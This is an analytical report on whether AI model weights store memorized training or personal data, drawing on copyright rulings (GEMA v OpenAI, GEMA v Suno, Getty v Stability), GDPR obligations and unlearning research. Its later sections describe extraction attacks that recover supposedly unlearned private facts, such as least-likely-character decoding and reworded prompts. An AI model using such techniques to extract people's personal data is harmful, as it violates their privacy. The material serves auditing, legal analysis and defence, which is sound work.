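In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between weights that a model uses for many purposes and weights that serve a few memorized texts. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when someone changes the weights slightly in a particular direction. If thousands of texts depend on that direction, the change makes the model worse at all of them and the average error rises steeply, but the average hardly changes if only one memorized passage depends on it.

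The researchers estimated the curvature of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, from about 20 million tokens of text. They split weight matrices in three of its layers into components, ranked these by curvature and removed the flattest. The method did not need a list of passages to suppress, but the researchers used some known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. The table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept.

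| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training passages | 3% |
| Reciting memorized historical quotations | 16% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Factual questions, no source text in the prompt | 74–86% |
| Factual questions, source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The two rows on factual questions matter most for the dispute over weights. The edited model answered almost as well as before when the prompt included a source text, so it could still understand questions and express answers. Without a source text, it lost between 14 and 26 percent of its performance, so the edit had evidently damaged either the facts in its weights or its access to them. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It dropped by 78 percent for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. At least in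 this model, a fact that links one little-known person to one company seems to depend on more specialized weights than a fact that many texts repeat.

The separation is far from complete. In one layer, the flattest half of the components responded only 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text. The edit also made the model worse at arithmetic and somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether arithmetic declined because the model had memorized sums or because the edit damaged a delicate general skill. Because the method works on memorized material in bulk, it could not identify or remove Mia's data in particular.

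Merullo and colleagues expect that suppressed text could return after further training, and they do not claim to have erased it permanently. Other methods have a similar weakness. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the techniques they tested seemed to hide the information rather than remove it.

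### How abstract are the patterns?

The experiments on editing and curvature are good evidence that weights can hold relationships as specific as one man's field of work or one company's chief executive, even if they are spread across many layers and neurons. Interpretability researchers have not found anything like a file on a person. Still, like the extraction of whole books, these experiments count against the general claim that weights contain only abstract patterns of language.

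The experiments are much weaker evidence about people like Mia. They mostly used landmarks, public figures and passages that the model could already recite, and Hase and colleagues deliberately kept only facts that GPT-J completed correctly. None traced a private detail that appeared once in the training data. To study Mia's diagnosis this way, researchers would first need some sign that the model can produce it, from either an extraction test or a comparison with a model trained without her data.

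## What have copyright courts decided about works held in weights?

Courts have had to decide whether a model's weights can hold a copy of training data. Copyright lets authors and publishers control who reproduces a work, and the EU's 2001 copyright directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". According to Lemley and Cooper, most of the more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI concern training, and a growing number concern outputs. Courts paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025, when judges in London and Munich reached apparently opposite results a week apart.

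### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favor.

LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) describes how GEMA's lawyers tested ChatGPT for memorized song lyrics. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. The lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o plain questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, how the chorus went and what the first verse was. They did not use web search, so the answers had to come from the weights. The answers differed from the originals in places, but the court found the lyrics recognizable.

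The GPT-4o part of the test looks less reliable because the lawyers used custom chatbots whose instructions described them as experts who know all song lyrics and can recite them correctly and in full. These instructions may have made the model more likely to recite lyrics, but they contained no lyrics themselves, so they cannot explain why the output matched the songs.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific training data and that their parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court disagreed. German law treats a work as reproduced if it has a physical form from which people can perceive it, even indirectly. According to the law firm CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, or that a user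 had to enter a prompt to see them. GEMA did not have to point to a separate record of the lyrics in the model.

OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works to analyze them. The court held that the exception covers copies made while preparing a dataset, but not copies that remain in the finished model. In its analysis *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the digital policy group Open Future reads the ruling as allowing training as long as the model does not memorize the works.

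The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

### Six melodies in Suno

GEMA's second case, against Suno, an American company whose service turns text into songs, was over the music rather than the lyrics. Suno accepted that it had trained its models on recordings of the six songs, which it had taken from YouTube by bypassing a download restriction.

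The same Munich court ruled on 31 July 2026. According to LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, and entered the same prompt repeatedly:

| Song | Style in the prompt | Times entered |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 |
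| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain only) | Latino pop | 4 |

The prompts specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, but for each song GEMA obtained at least one output in which the court recognized the original music. According to Conventus Law's summary, the court reasoned that lyrics affect where the stresses fall, but a composer could set the same words to a different tune. So if Suno produced the original tune, the court reasoned, that tune must have come from the model.

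Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the matches by supplying full lyrics and trying 338 times. The court replied that a user steers a model by using suggestive prompts to push it toward a particular result. It said that repeating a prompt does not do this, because the input, the parameters and the probabilities stay the same.

This answers the claim that GEMA put the melodies into the outputs well, but it doesn't fully address the repeated prompting. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had 352 versions of "Atemlos" to choose from, and it told the court that it had picked the most striking example for each song. Searching hundreds of pop songs makes it more likely that a few bars will resemble a famous tune by chance. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court ruled out chance because the matches were too long and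 complex, which is probably right for a whole melody. The evidence would have been stronger with a control. GEMA could have run the same number of prompts with lyrics from songs released after Suno's training and checked how often the real tune appeared.

The full lyrics in the prompts are a smaller problem. They identified the song GEMA wanted, much as a name identifies the person a question is about, but they did not contain the tune. Those prompts don't show how often a user who typed only a title would get the same result. GEMA answered that users commonly paste in original lyrics. Morrison Foerster expects the court's treatment of the prompts to be a central issue on appeal.

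The court ordered Suno to stop reproducing the six works in Germany by storing them "in the form of parameters or other data structures" in the models behind versions 3.5 and 4. Each violation could cost Suno up to €250,000. The judgment is not final, but GEMA can enforce this order in the meantime if it puts up €150,000 as security. The order on storage applies only in Germany, so Suno might comply by moving the files to servers abroad. A separate order bars Suno from offering such a model to the public in Germany.

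### Is a model like an MP3?

The court compared Suno's model with two file formats that use lossy compression, which discards some information. An MP3 file drops detail that listeners barely hear, but an MP3 of "Rasputin" is still a copy of "Rasputin". A progressive JPEG stores a picture in several passes, from coarse to fine, so the information about any one spot is scattered through the file.

These comparisons answer the objections that weights lose detail and that no part of the file holds the song, but they are less helpful in showing that a particular song is there. An MP3 encoder keeps a recognizable version of every song it processes. Training is not designed to do this, and Suno's model may have kept nothing recognizable from most of the millions of recordings in its training data. The analogy therefore shows only that weights can hold a copy, and GEMA still needed the outputs to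 show that Suno's weights held these six songs.

Suno argued that its parameters could not hold even 1 percent of the training data. The court replied that GEMA's claim covered only six songs and that research links memorization to how often a work appears in the training data.

A rough calculation supports the court. A three-and-a-half-minute song takes up about 37 megabytes at CD quality and 3.4 megabytes as an ordinary MP3. If its melody has 400 notes at 10 bits each, the melody needs only 500 bytes. A model could therefore lose almost everything in a recording and still retain the tune. The court held that what the model takes from a work matters, not how much. This relaxed its approach in the OpenAI case, where it had described the lyrics as taken over "completely".

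The court also read the text and data mining exception more narrowly. According to Conventus Law, it said the exception does not cover training on protected works at all if current technology cannot prevent memorization. That is hard to reconcile with Open Future's reading of the first judgment. Researchers have found some memorized text in most of the large models they have tested, so developers could rarely rely on the exception if courts applied this rule strictly.

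### London: a finding that nobody contested

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued the developer of the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* points out that Getty never argued that the model was a copy or included one, so this decision is less opposed to the Munich rulings than it looks. Stability had trained the model outside the UK, so Getty needed a claim about importing the finished model. UK law forbids importing an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that the weights were one because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Smith rejected this argument,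 holding that an infringing copy must be a copy.

The judge therefore did not have to choose between rival experts on whether a particular photograph was stored in the weights. Her ruling that a model with no stored work is not an infringing copy is compatible with the Munich court's ruling that a model with a stored work can be one. Her decision is weak authority for the claim that models never store their training data.

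CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Smith allowed Getty to appeal because no UK court had considered the question before. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the main issue as whether a model must "store an actual copy" to count as an infringing copy. If Getty wins, UK law could treat weights as infringing even if they contain no work, so a win would be little evidence of what they contain.

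### Luxembourg and the United States

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced the articles in the chatbot's answers. Lawyers had hoped the case would settle how EU law treats memorization.

The Court of Justice of the European Union may not answer the questions about training. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to do so. According to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He wants the Court to answer questions about articles that Gemini fetches from the web while a user waits. Those articles never need to be in the weights.

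In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses training and the trained model but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he considers training usually lawful under the text and data mining exception if the developer had lawful access to the works. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, which was still deliberating according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

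Lemley and Cooper note that American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of works it has memorized. In *Andersen v Stability AI* (2023) and *Kadrey v Meta* (2025), judges rejected the broader claim that a model infringes copyright simply because its developer trained it on protected works. A claimant who could extract a particular book from a model would be making a different argument. The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States but did not decide whether the weights were copies under that law.

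### Is a memorized work a copy?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in 2024, before the Munich rulings, that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law. They reason that memorization happens during training, because using the model afterward does not change its weights. If a user gets "Rasputin" out of a model with a prompt that lacks the tune, the tune must already have been in the model. A filter that blocked the output would leave that copy in place.

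Critics of the OpenAI ruling think it confuses being able to produce a work with possessing it. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the ruling stretches "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a commentary on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, objects that GEMA's evidence consisted only of what ChatGPT could be induced to output and assumptions about what that output revealed about the parameters.

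The critics' objection is not very convincing as a point about evidence. Every test of a storage medium involves reading something back from it, and a scratched disc that plays once in 176 attempts still holds the song. When the lyrics were in the training data but not in the prompt, and web search was off, the critics need to explain where else the words could have come from.

Their view is stronger as an argument about what "copy" should mean. A disc plays the same song each time, whereas weights hold learned relationships from which software may produce the song on one run and something else on the next. One could argue that the copy exists only once the song is produced, and that authors are adequately protected if they can sue over the output. It is also unclear how easy a passage must be to recover before it counts as a copy. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized some passages that would take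 thousands of years of sampling to appear. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition allows reconstruction by any means, so it might make even those passages copies, although nobody could read them without already knowing them.

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will adopt a rule between these positions, counting only easily extracted works as copies. Under that rule, lyrics that ChatGPT recites on request would probably count, but a tune that takes 176 prompts might not. They find this result unsatisfying as policy. Cooper co-wrote both articles. Lemley used to represent the AI companies in several of the American cases, though he reports having no clients as of July 2026.

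The wording of the EU directive supports the Munich court. The phrase "any form" is broad enough to include probability values, and it does not require a copy to play back reliably.

### From songs to personal data

None of these courts applied the GDPR. In the OpenAI case, GEMA claimed that wrongly attributing altered lyrics to songwriters violated their personality rights, which are a separate part of German law, but the court dismissed the claim.

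The Munich court's handling of technical evidence is the main part of the case that carries over to data protection. OpenAI's defense resembled HmbBfDI's argument that weights hold only general relationships between tokens. To settle this, the court compared training data with outputs instead of searching the weights for a stored record. It ruled out the prompt and web search as sources of the answer, then asked what else could explain the match. A data protection authority could do the same with Mia's phone number, though a match on a fact that is easier to guess would prove less.

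The court also expected the developer to respond to the evidence. In the Suno case, it refused to appoint an expert partly because Suno had not engaged with the memorization studies before the court or offered another explanation. Data protection authorities have even more reason to expect a response, since the EDPB already expects developers to show that a model is anonymous.

Some of the court's technical assumptions are not reliable in other settings. In the OpenAI case, it recorded as undisputed that researchers can tell whether an output is memorized without seeing the training data, by combining measures such as the probability the model assigns to the text. This may work for long, distinctive lyrics, but membership tests often do little better than guessing for a record that appeared once in the training data.

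Copyright and data protection law differ most in what must survive in the weights. Copyright protects expression, so a court asks whether it can recognize the work's original words, notes or images. Personal data need only relate to an identifiable person. "Mia Müller has lied" is almost certainly too short and ordinary for copyright protection, but it is personal data if it identifies her. If a model turns her forum post about epilepsy into "the vet in Husum has seizures", it discloses her illness without copying any of her expression. An image model could generate a recognizable face in a new pose without reproducing any photograph. Stable Diffusion could therefore hold personal data about the people in Getty's pictures even if it stores none of the pictures.

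Conversely, a model that contains the tune of "Rasputin" can be an infringing copy without revealing anything about a private person. GEMA's victories show that a court can find specific training data in weights, but not that those weights contain personal data.

Effort also plays a different role in copyright law than under the GDPR. The court did not treat the number of attempts as important when deciding whether Suno's model held a copy. The number did matter for a separate claim, that Suno had made the songs available to users at a time of their choosing. GEMA lost that claim because some matches had taken up to 176 prompts. The GDPR makes effort part of the definition of identifiability, so an authority would have to consider it when deciding whether weights contain personal data. The effort in the Suno case would have been small, since Suno sells 500 songs a month for $10, enough to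 cover every attempt at "Atemlos". But GEMA already had the complete lyrics, while a stranger looking for Mia's phone number might have only her name.

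## What follows if a model does contain personal data?

The Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing six songs in its models because Suno had no right to copy them. Finding personal data in a model's weights has a less direct effect, because the GDPR lets an organization hold personal data if it has a legal basis and respects people's rights. A developer can therefore keep a model that is not anonymous, but the developer and everyone else who holds a copy must justify keeping it.

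### A legal basis for every copy

A developer can't ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so it will usually rely on its legitimate interests. The EDPB divides the assessment into three steps. The developer must have a lawful, specific and real interest, such as offering a chatbot that assists users. It must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way of achieving it. Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's. In Mia Müller's case, an authority might ask whether she could have expected a forum post to end up in a chatbot.

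Information about Mia's epilepsy is health data, which the GDPR forbids processing unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that the person has clearly made public herself. Mia's own post might qualify, but a neighbor's post about her seizures would not, and a developer may be unable to tell which one the model learned from.

A company that downloads the model only to summarize documents has a legitimate interest in the summaries but not in Mia's personal data, so it would have to argue that no suitable model without such data exists. The EDPB attaches importance to filters that the company cannot bypass, but downloaded weights rarely come with such filters.

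Publishing the weights is also processing. If the developer later corrects or erases someone's data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that allowed anonymous downloads doesn't know who received the weights.

According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the member states' proposed Article 88bis would make this basis explicit for developing and operating AI models, but the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its position until February 2027.

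### When the training was unlawful

Suppose a developer trained its model on personal data without a legal basis. The EDPB's Opinion distinguishes three scenarios.

In the first scenario, the weights retain personal data and *the developer itself uses the model*. If an authority orders the developer to delete the data, it can't keep using that data. Without such an order, the authority has to decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it.

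In the second scenario, the weights retain personal data and *another company uses the model*. The authority assesses each company's conduct separately. The company using the model should have checked where the training data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a court or authority had found the training unlawful. This check should be more thorough for riskier uses. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law. The EDPB treats this declaration as relevant but not conclusive.

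In the third case, the model is anonymous, so the unlawful training does not affect its later use. The authority can still penalize the developer for the training, and the developer must do more than assert that the model is anonymous.

HmbBfDI applies the result of the third scenario to every language model. In its example, an organization uses another company's model and then learns that the developer had no legal basis for the training. HmbBfDI holds the developer alone responsible and considers the organization's use lawful. On this view, a company could adopt a model the day after a court ruled its training unlawful, whereas the EDPB would expect the company to take the ruling into account.

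HmbBfDI's position offers certainty, and a customer can't inspect trillions of tokens of training text. But the EDPB asks for a check of the available facts, not a full audit. A weakness of the EDPB's position is that it doesn't explain what a company should do if it checked properly and the breach came to light later. National law can also be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

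### Asking what a model holds

In HmbBfDI's view, the rights of access, correction and, under certain conditions, erasure apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model, and neither does the duty to keep data accurate apply to the model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that if a model is itself personal data, these rights apply to it too.

Unlike a right to see outputs, a right to see the data in the model would cover what the chatbot could produce about Mia as well as what it has already produced. No known method can list everything that a set of weights holds about one person.

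A complaint against OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. In June 2023, someone asked the company for a copy of all the personal data about them used to train its models. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data is not organized by person and has no index like a search engine's. It said it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but had found no instance of this person's. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training. The Commission asked the complainant to say if they were dissatisfied, received no reply and closed the case. The record mentions no test of the existing models.

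OpenAI's explanation justifies an incomplete answer, but it could have given a fuller one. A search for Mia's email address would miss a post that she signed only with her name. She could also supply her username, phone number and town for the developer to search. The developer could then measure how likely the model is to produce each detail it finds. This would still miss some of what the weights hold, but Mia would learn much more than from a search for her email address alone.

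### What a false murder story shows about the weights

In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure. According to noyb (2025), Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and had received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But the answer correctly stated that he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap it gave between the two boys was close to the real one.

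noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine. Ireland's DPC has since taken over the case, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026.

The complaint about accuracy doesn't depend on what the weights contain, because the answer named Holmen, a real person, and made false claims about him. HmbBfDI would also let him demand a correction of the output. But noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) goes further and argues that a company may not hide false information from users while still processing it internally. That argument works only if the model contains the false information.

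ChatGPT's false murder story about Holmen is poor evidence that the model had stored that claim. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that such errors are new content, not reproductions of incorrect training data. A model trained on thousands of crime reports could compose one about Holmen even if no document ever connected him with a crime. But this doesn't apply to every false answer. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recalls a court reporter whom ChatGPT accused of committing crimes he had covered. The accusation was false, but his name really was linked to the crimes, and the model had probably learned that link from his articles.

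The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes the origin of the true details about Holmen as unclear. They may have come from the training data, but they could also be lucky guesses. As a rough estimate, suppose that 1 in 25 Norwegians comes from Trondheim and that 1 in 30 parents has exactly three children, all boys. A random story would then get both details right about once in 750 tries. That seems unlikely for one person, but if 10,000 Norwegian parents received invented life stories, about 13 of the stories would match this well, and those parents would be the most likely to complain.

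OpenAI could test whether the old model's weights held information about Holmen. It could search its training data for his name, then run the old model many times without web search, using his name and a few hundred invented Norwegian ones. If "Trondheim" and "three sons" appeared much more often with his name, the weights probably held something about him. Testing today's ChatGPT wouldn't settle the question, because it searches the web when someone asks about a person.

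noyb also suggests that the false story may remain in OpenAI's data because ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default. This is possible, but noyb gives no evidence that it happened. The correction that noyb wants could itself put more of Holmen's data into the weights, since OpenAI might have to train the model on true facts about him. Training it to decline questions about him would require less.

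### Four ways to stop a model from producing the data

The most thorough remedy is *retraining* the model from scratch on text without Mia's data. This works only if the developer also finds the near-copies, and retraining a large model after every request is unaffordable.

*Output filters*, at the other extreme, are quick and cheap but leave the weights unchanged. To block Mia's phone number, the developer has to keep it on a list, and a filter that blocks her name would also block answers about every other Mia Müller. According to noyb, OpenAI said in an earlier case that it could block a public figure's date of birth on certain prompts but couldn't correct it. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that this complaint also went to the Irish authority.

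A filter may help make it lawful to keep Mia's number in the weights, even though it doesn't erase the number. The EDPB lists filters among the measures that may help a company show that people's interests don't outweigh its own.

*Editing* selected weights is better suited to correcting data than deleting it, because the usual methods replace one fact with another, and the model can still give the old answer when a question is worded differently.

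*Unlearning* techniques try to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what they change. Some alter the user's prompt before it reaches the model. Others alter how the next token is chosen. One of these trains a second model to memorize the unwanted data, then subtracts a multiple of its scores from the original model's scores. Neither approach changes the original weights, and training a second model leaves the developer with another model that contains Mia's data.

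A third group trains the original model further, but in reverse: the developer adjusts the weights to increase the error on the text it wants the model to forget. In simplified form, the training program tries to maximize

L = (average error on the text to forget) + λ × (average score on the text to keep)

The second part rewards the model for keeping its other abilities, and λ sets how much this part counts. A variant called preference optimization instead trains the model to answer the relevant questions with a refusal such as "I don't know".

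### Getting the data back

Hu and colleagues tested whether further training removes private facts. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They trained an open model with about 7 billion parameters until it could recite every fact, then applied five unlearning methods to a few of them.

After one of the methods that increase the error, the model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then allowed it only letters and digits, in the order that Canadian postcodes use, and picked the *least* likely character each time. This recovered about 97 percent of the postcode characters. The unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking, where anyone who knew the method could find them. The test covered only five people, but the format allows 17.6 million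 combinations, so luck can't explain the result. The same procedure did no better than chance on a model that the researchers had trained without these facts.

For the method that teaches refusals, they picked the *most* likely permitted character instead. The table shows the average error, where 0 means they recovered the fact perfectly.

| Fact | Error when asked normally | Error with restricted choices |
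|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Recovery of this kind is evidence that the data had stayed in the weights. The facts were random, so the model couldn't have derived them from anything else it knew, and the researchers didn't put them in the prompt. Mia's phone number couldn't be derived either. This argument wouldn't hold for something a model could derive. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests whether models can rediscover well-known algorithms after unlearning, and a success there might come from fresh reasoning.

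However, some of the recovered postcode information may have come from the unlearning itself. To increase the model's error on a postcode, the developer has to train the model on that postcode, marking the correct characters as the ones to avoid. The same procedure might therefore write a postcode into a model that had never memorized it. Hu and colleagues know that their original model had memorized the postcodes, but they didn't measure this effect by running the unlearning on the model trained without the postcodes. A developer that used this method on Mia's number without first checking whether the model had retained it could add the number to a model that didn't contain it. The refusal results don't have this problem, because that training paired the questions with refusals and never included the answers.

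One of the five methods, negative preference optimization, made recovery much harder than the other four did, but a search through many candidate postcodes still came closer to the right ones than random guessing. More generally, the settings that made recovery harder often damaged the model's other abilities.

These attacks require access to the model's probabilities, which a chatbot user usually lacks, but other researchers have recovered information with prompts alone. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that unlearning mainly shifts a model's focus away from certain key words in a question. Adding a phrase that stressed those words brought back some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. This left the weights unchanged, so it is cleaner evidence than recovery by further training, which produces a new model and might add information. *Rethinking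 Benign Relearning* (2026) cites other studies in which unlearned models leaked information after researchers reworded or translated the questions.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, examined models' internal activity before and after unlearning. Simple probes could still read information about the forgotten data, and models that retained more of it tended to be more vulnerable to reconstruction attacks. A developer's own test report may miss this. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that good scores on ordinary questions can create a false sense of security, because those questions don't show what a determined attacker could recover.

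### When should an authority order a model's deletion?

If developers can't reliably remove one person's data from a model, an authority has to either accept a partial remedy or order a drastic one. The EDPB's list of possible measures includes a fine, a temporary restriction and erasing part of the training data. Where partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the erasure of all the training data, the model or both.

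The case for strict orders is that a right to erasure is worth little if nobody can enforce it. The developer chose both to train on personal data and to use a technology from which it can't delete that data. If the difficulty of deletion were a complete defense, a company could avoid its duty to erase personal data by building systems that make erasure impossible.

But deleting a large model to remove one phone number would take a service away from millions of people and destroy much lawful work. It might not protect Mia, since an order against the developer doesn't delete the copies that others have downloaded. The EDPB requires any order to be proportionate. Authorities may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining the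 model.

The more a developer has spent on a model, the easier it is to argue that deleting it would be excessive. An authority can limit this advantage by setting a deadline instead of demanding immediate deletion. For Mia's phone number, it could require the developer to add a filter at once, remove the number from the next model's training data, and delete the old weights when that model replaces them. Developers replace their commercial models often, so this would cost far less than a special round of training. OpenAI promised to filter one person's data out of future training but set no date for deleting the existing models, so its promise covers only part of this remedy.

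Immediate deletion is easier to justify for a small model trained on stolen patient records. The model could seriously harm patients by revealing their diagnoses, much of what it learned came from data its developer had no right to use, and training a replacement on lawful records might cost little.

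## What could each technical finding prove in a regulatory dispute?

Before an authority orders a developer to delete or repair a model, the authority has to establish what the model holds, and the developer has most of the evidence. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, and Article 24 requires them to take measures that let them demonstrate it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) tells authorities to check this both for models the public can use and for models only the company's own staff can use.

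Who has to prove what depends on the claim. A developer that calls its model anonymous has to back that up. An authority that accuses the developer of keeping Mia Müller's diagnosis in the weights needs evidence about the weights. If Mia complains to the authority, she only has to give it a reason to investigate. If she sues for compensation, she has to show that she suffered damage.

A company that only downloaded the weights can also argue that it has no duty to demonstrate compliance, because that duty falls on controllers and a company that holds only anonymous data isn't one. In its draft guidelines on anonymization, the EDPB calls the holder an "entity" because whether it is a controller depends on whether the data are personal, which has to be decided first. The developer can't use this argument because it collected personal data and trained on them, which makes it a controller for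 the training regardless of what the weights retain.

Article 58 lets authorities audit a controller, order it to provide any information they need, and get access to personal data and all other necessary information. They can also enter premises and inspect equipment, subject to procedural law. Because these powers are not limited to personal data, a developer would struggle to withhold the weights on the ground that they are anonymous.

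The useful evidence is the weights, the training text, and the logs of prompts, searches and answers. The developer of a commercial chatbot usually has all of these. If a developer publishes its weights, anyone can test them, but only the developer has the full training text, and each company that runs the model keeps its own logs. Mia has only a screenshot and her knowledge of the facts about herself. An authority should ask for the other evidence early, because companies delete logs and replace models.

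### Five different claims

Suppose that Mia complains about a chatbot that mentioned her epilepsy. The dispute could involve five factual claims:

- *Training use:* the developer trained the model on a particular record, such as her forum post.
- *Output:* the model can produce the information.
- *Dependence:* without that record, the model would not produce the information, or would do so much less often.
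- *Source:* the information comes from the weights and not from a search or the prompt.
- *Access:* someone could realistically obtain it.

A developer can train a model on Mia's post without leaving anything recoverable in the weights. A model that was not trained on the post can still output "epilepsy", either as a guess or because its training data included a neighbor's page with the same information.

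Evidence that data was used in training matters most for deciding whether the training was lawful. To find that the weights contain Mia's personal data, an authority needs evidence of source and access, and some evidence of dependence. The legal standard for dependence is looser than the one researchers use. If five pages mention her epilepsy, removing one may change nothing, but the model has still learned about her illness from text about her.

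| Method | Claims it can support | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Output; access, if the prompts and number of attempts are realistic; source, if search is off and the prompt doesn't supply the answer; training use, if the text is long | A short fact may be a guess; a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt |
| Membership inference | Training use, more easily for a collection than for one record | The rate of false accusations is unknown; similar text can trigger it |
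| Training with and without the record | Dependence and source | Copies remain in the data; chance differences between training runs look like an effect |
| Probing | Source, if the probe does much better on the trained model than on an untrained one | The probe learns the answer from its own examples or from the name |
| Causal tracing | Source | Results vary with the setup; it doesn't identify the record |

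### Can membership inference prove training use?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that it can't, at least for large commercial models. A positive result is convincing only if the tester knows how often the test would accuse a developer that had not used the record. For a record x, this false-positive rate is

FPR = Pr[the test flags x | the developer trained the model without x]

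To measure the test's false positive rate, the tester would have to train many versions of the model without x and count how many the test flags. An outsider has neither the training data nor the money to do this.

Testers therefore substitute records that the model cannot have seen, such as forum posts written after its training, and count how many the test wrongly flags as training data. But a low count may show only that the test can tell newer posts from older ones.

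Even perfectly matched posts would not solve the problem. Suppose half of all models trained without Mia's post would still predict it easily, but no model would easily predict any other post outside its training data. A tester who checked the other posts would measure a false-positive rate of zero, while the true rate for Mia's post would be 50 percent.

Another substitute is to compare a published text with versions that the author considered but never published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias use that name often. Publishing a text changes what other people write, so removing the text from the training data does not remove its influence.

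Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests they examined often flagged records that closely resembled a training record but were not in the training data. An accused developer could demonstrate this to a judge to discredit the auditor. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, had already urged researchers to stop reporting average accuracy and instead report how many training records a test identifies when it produces almost no false positives. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

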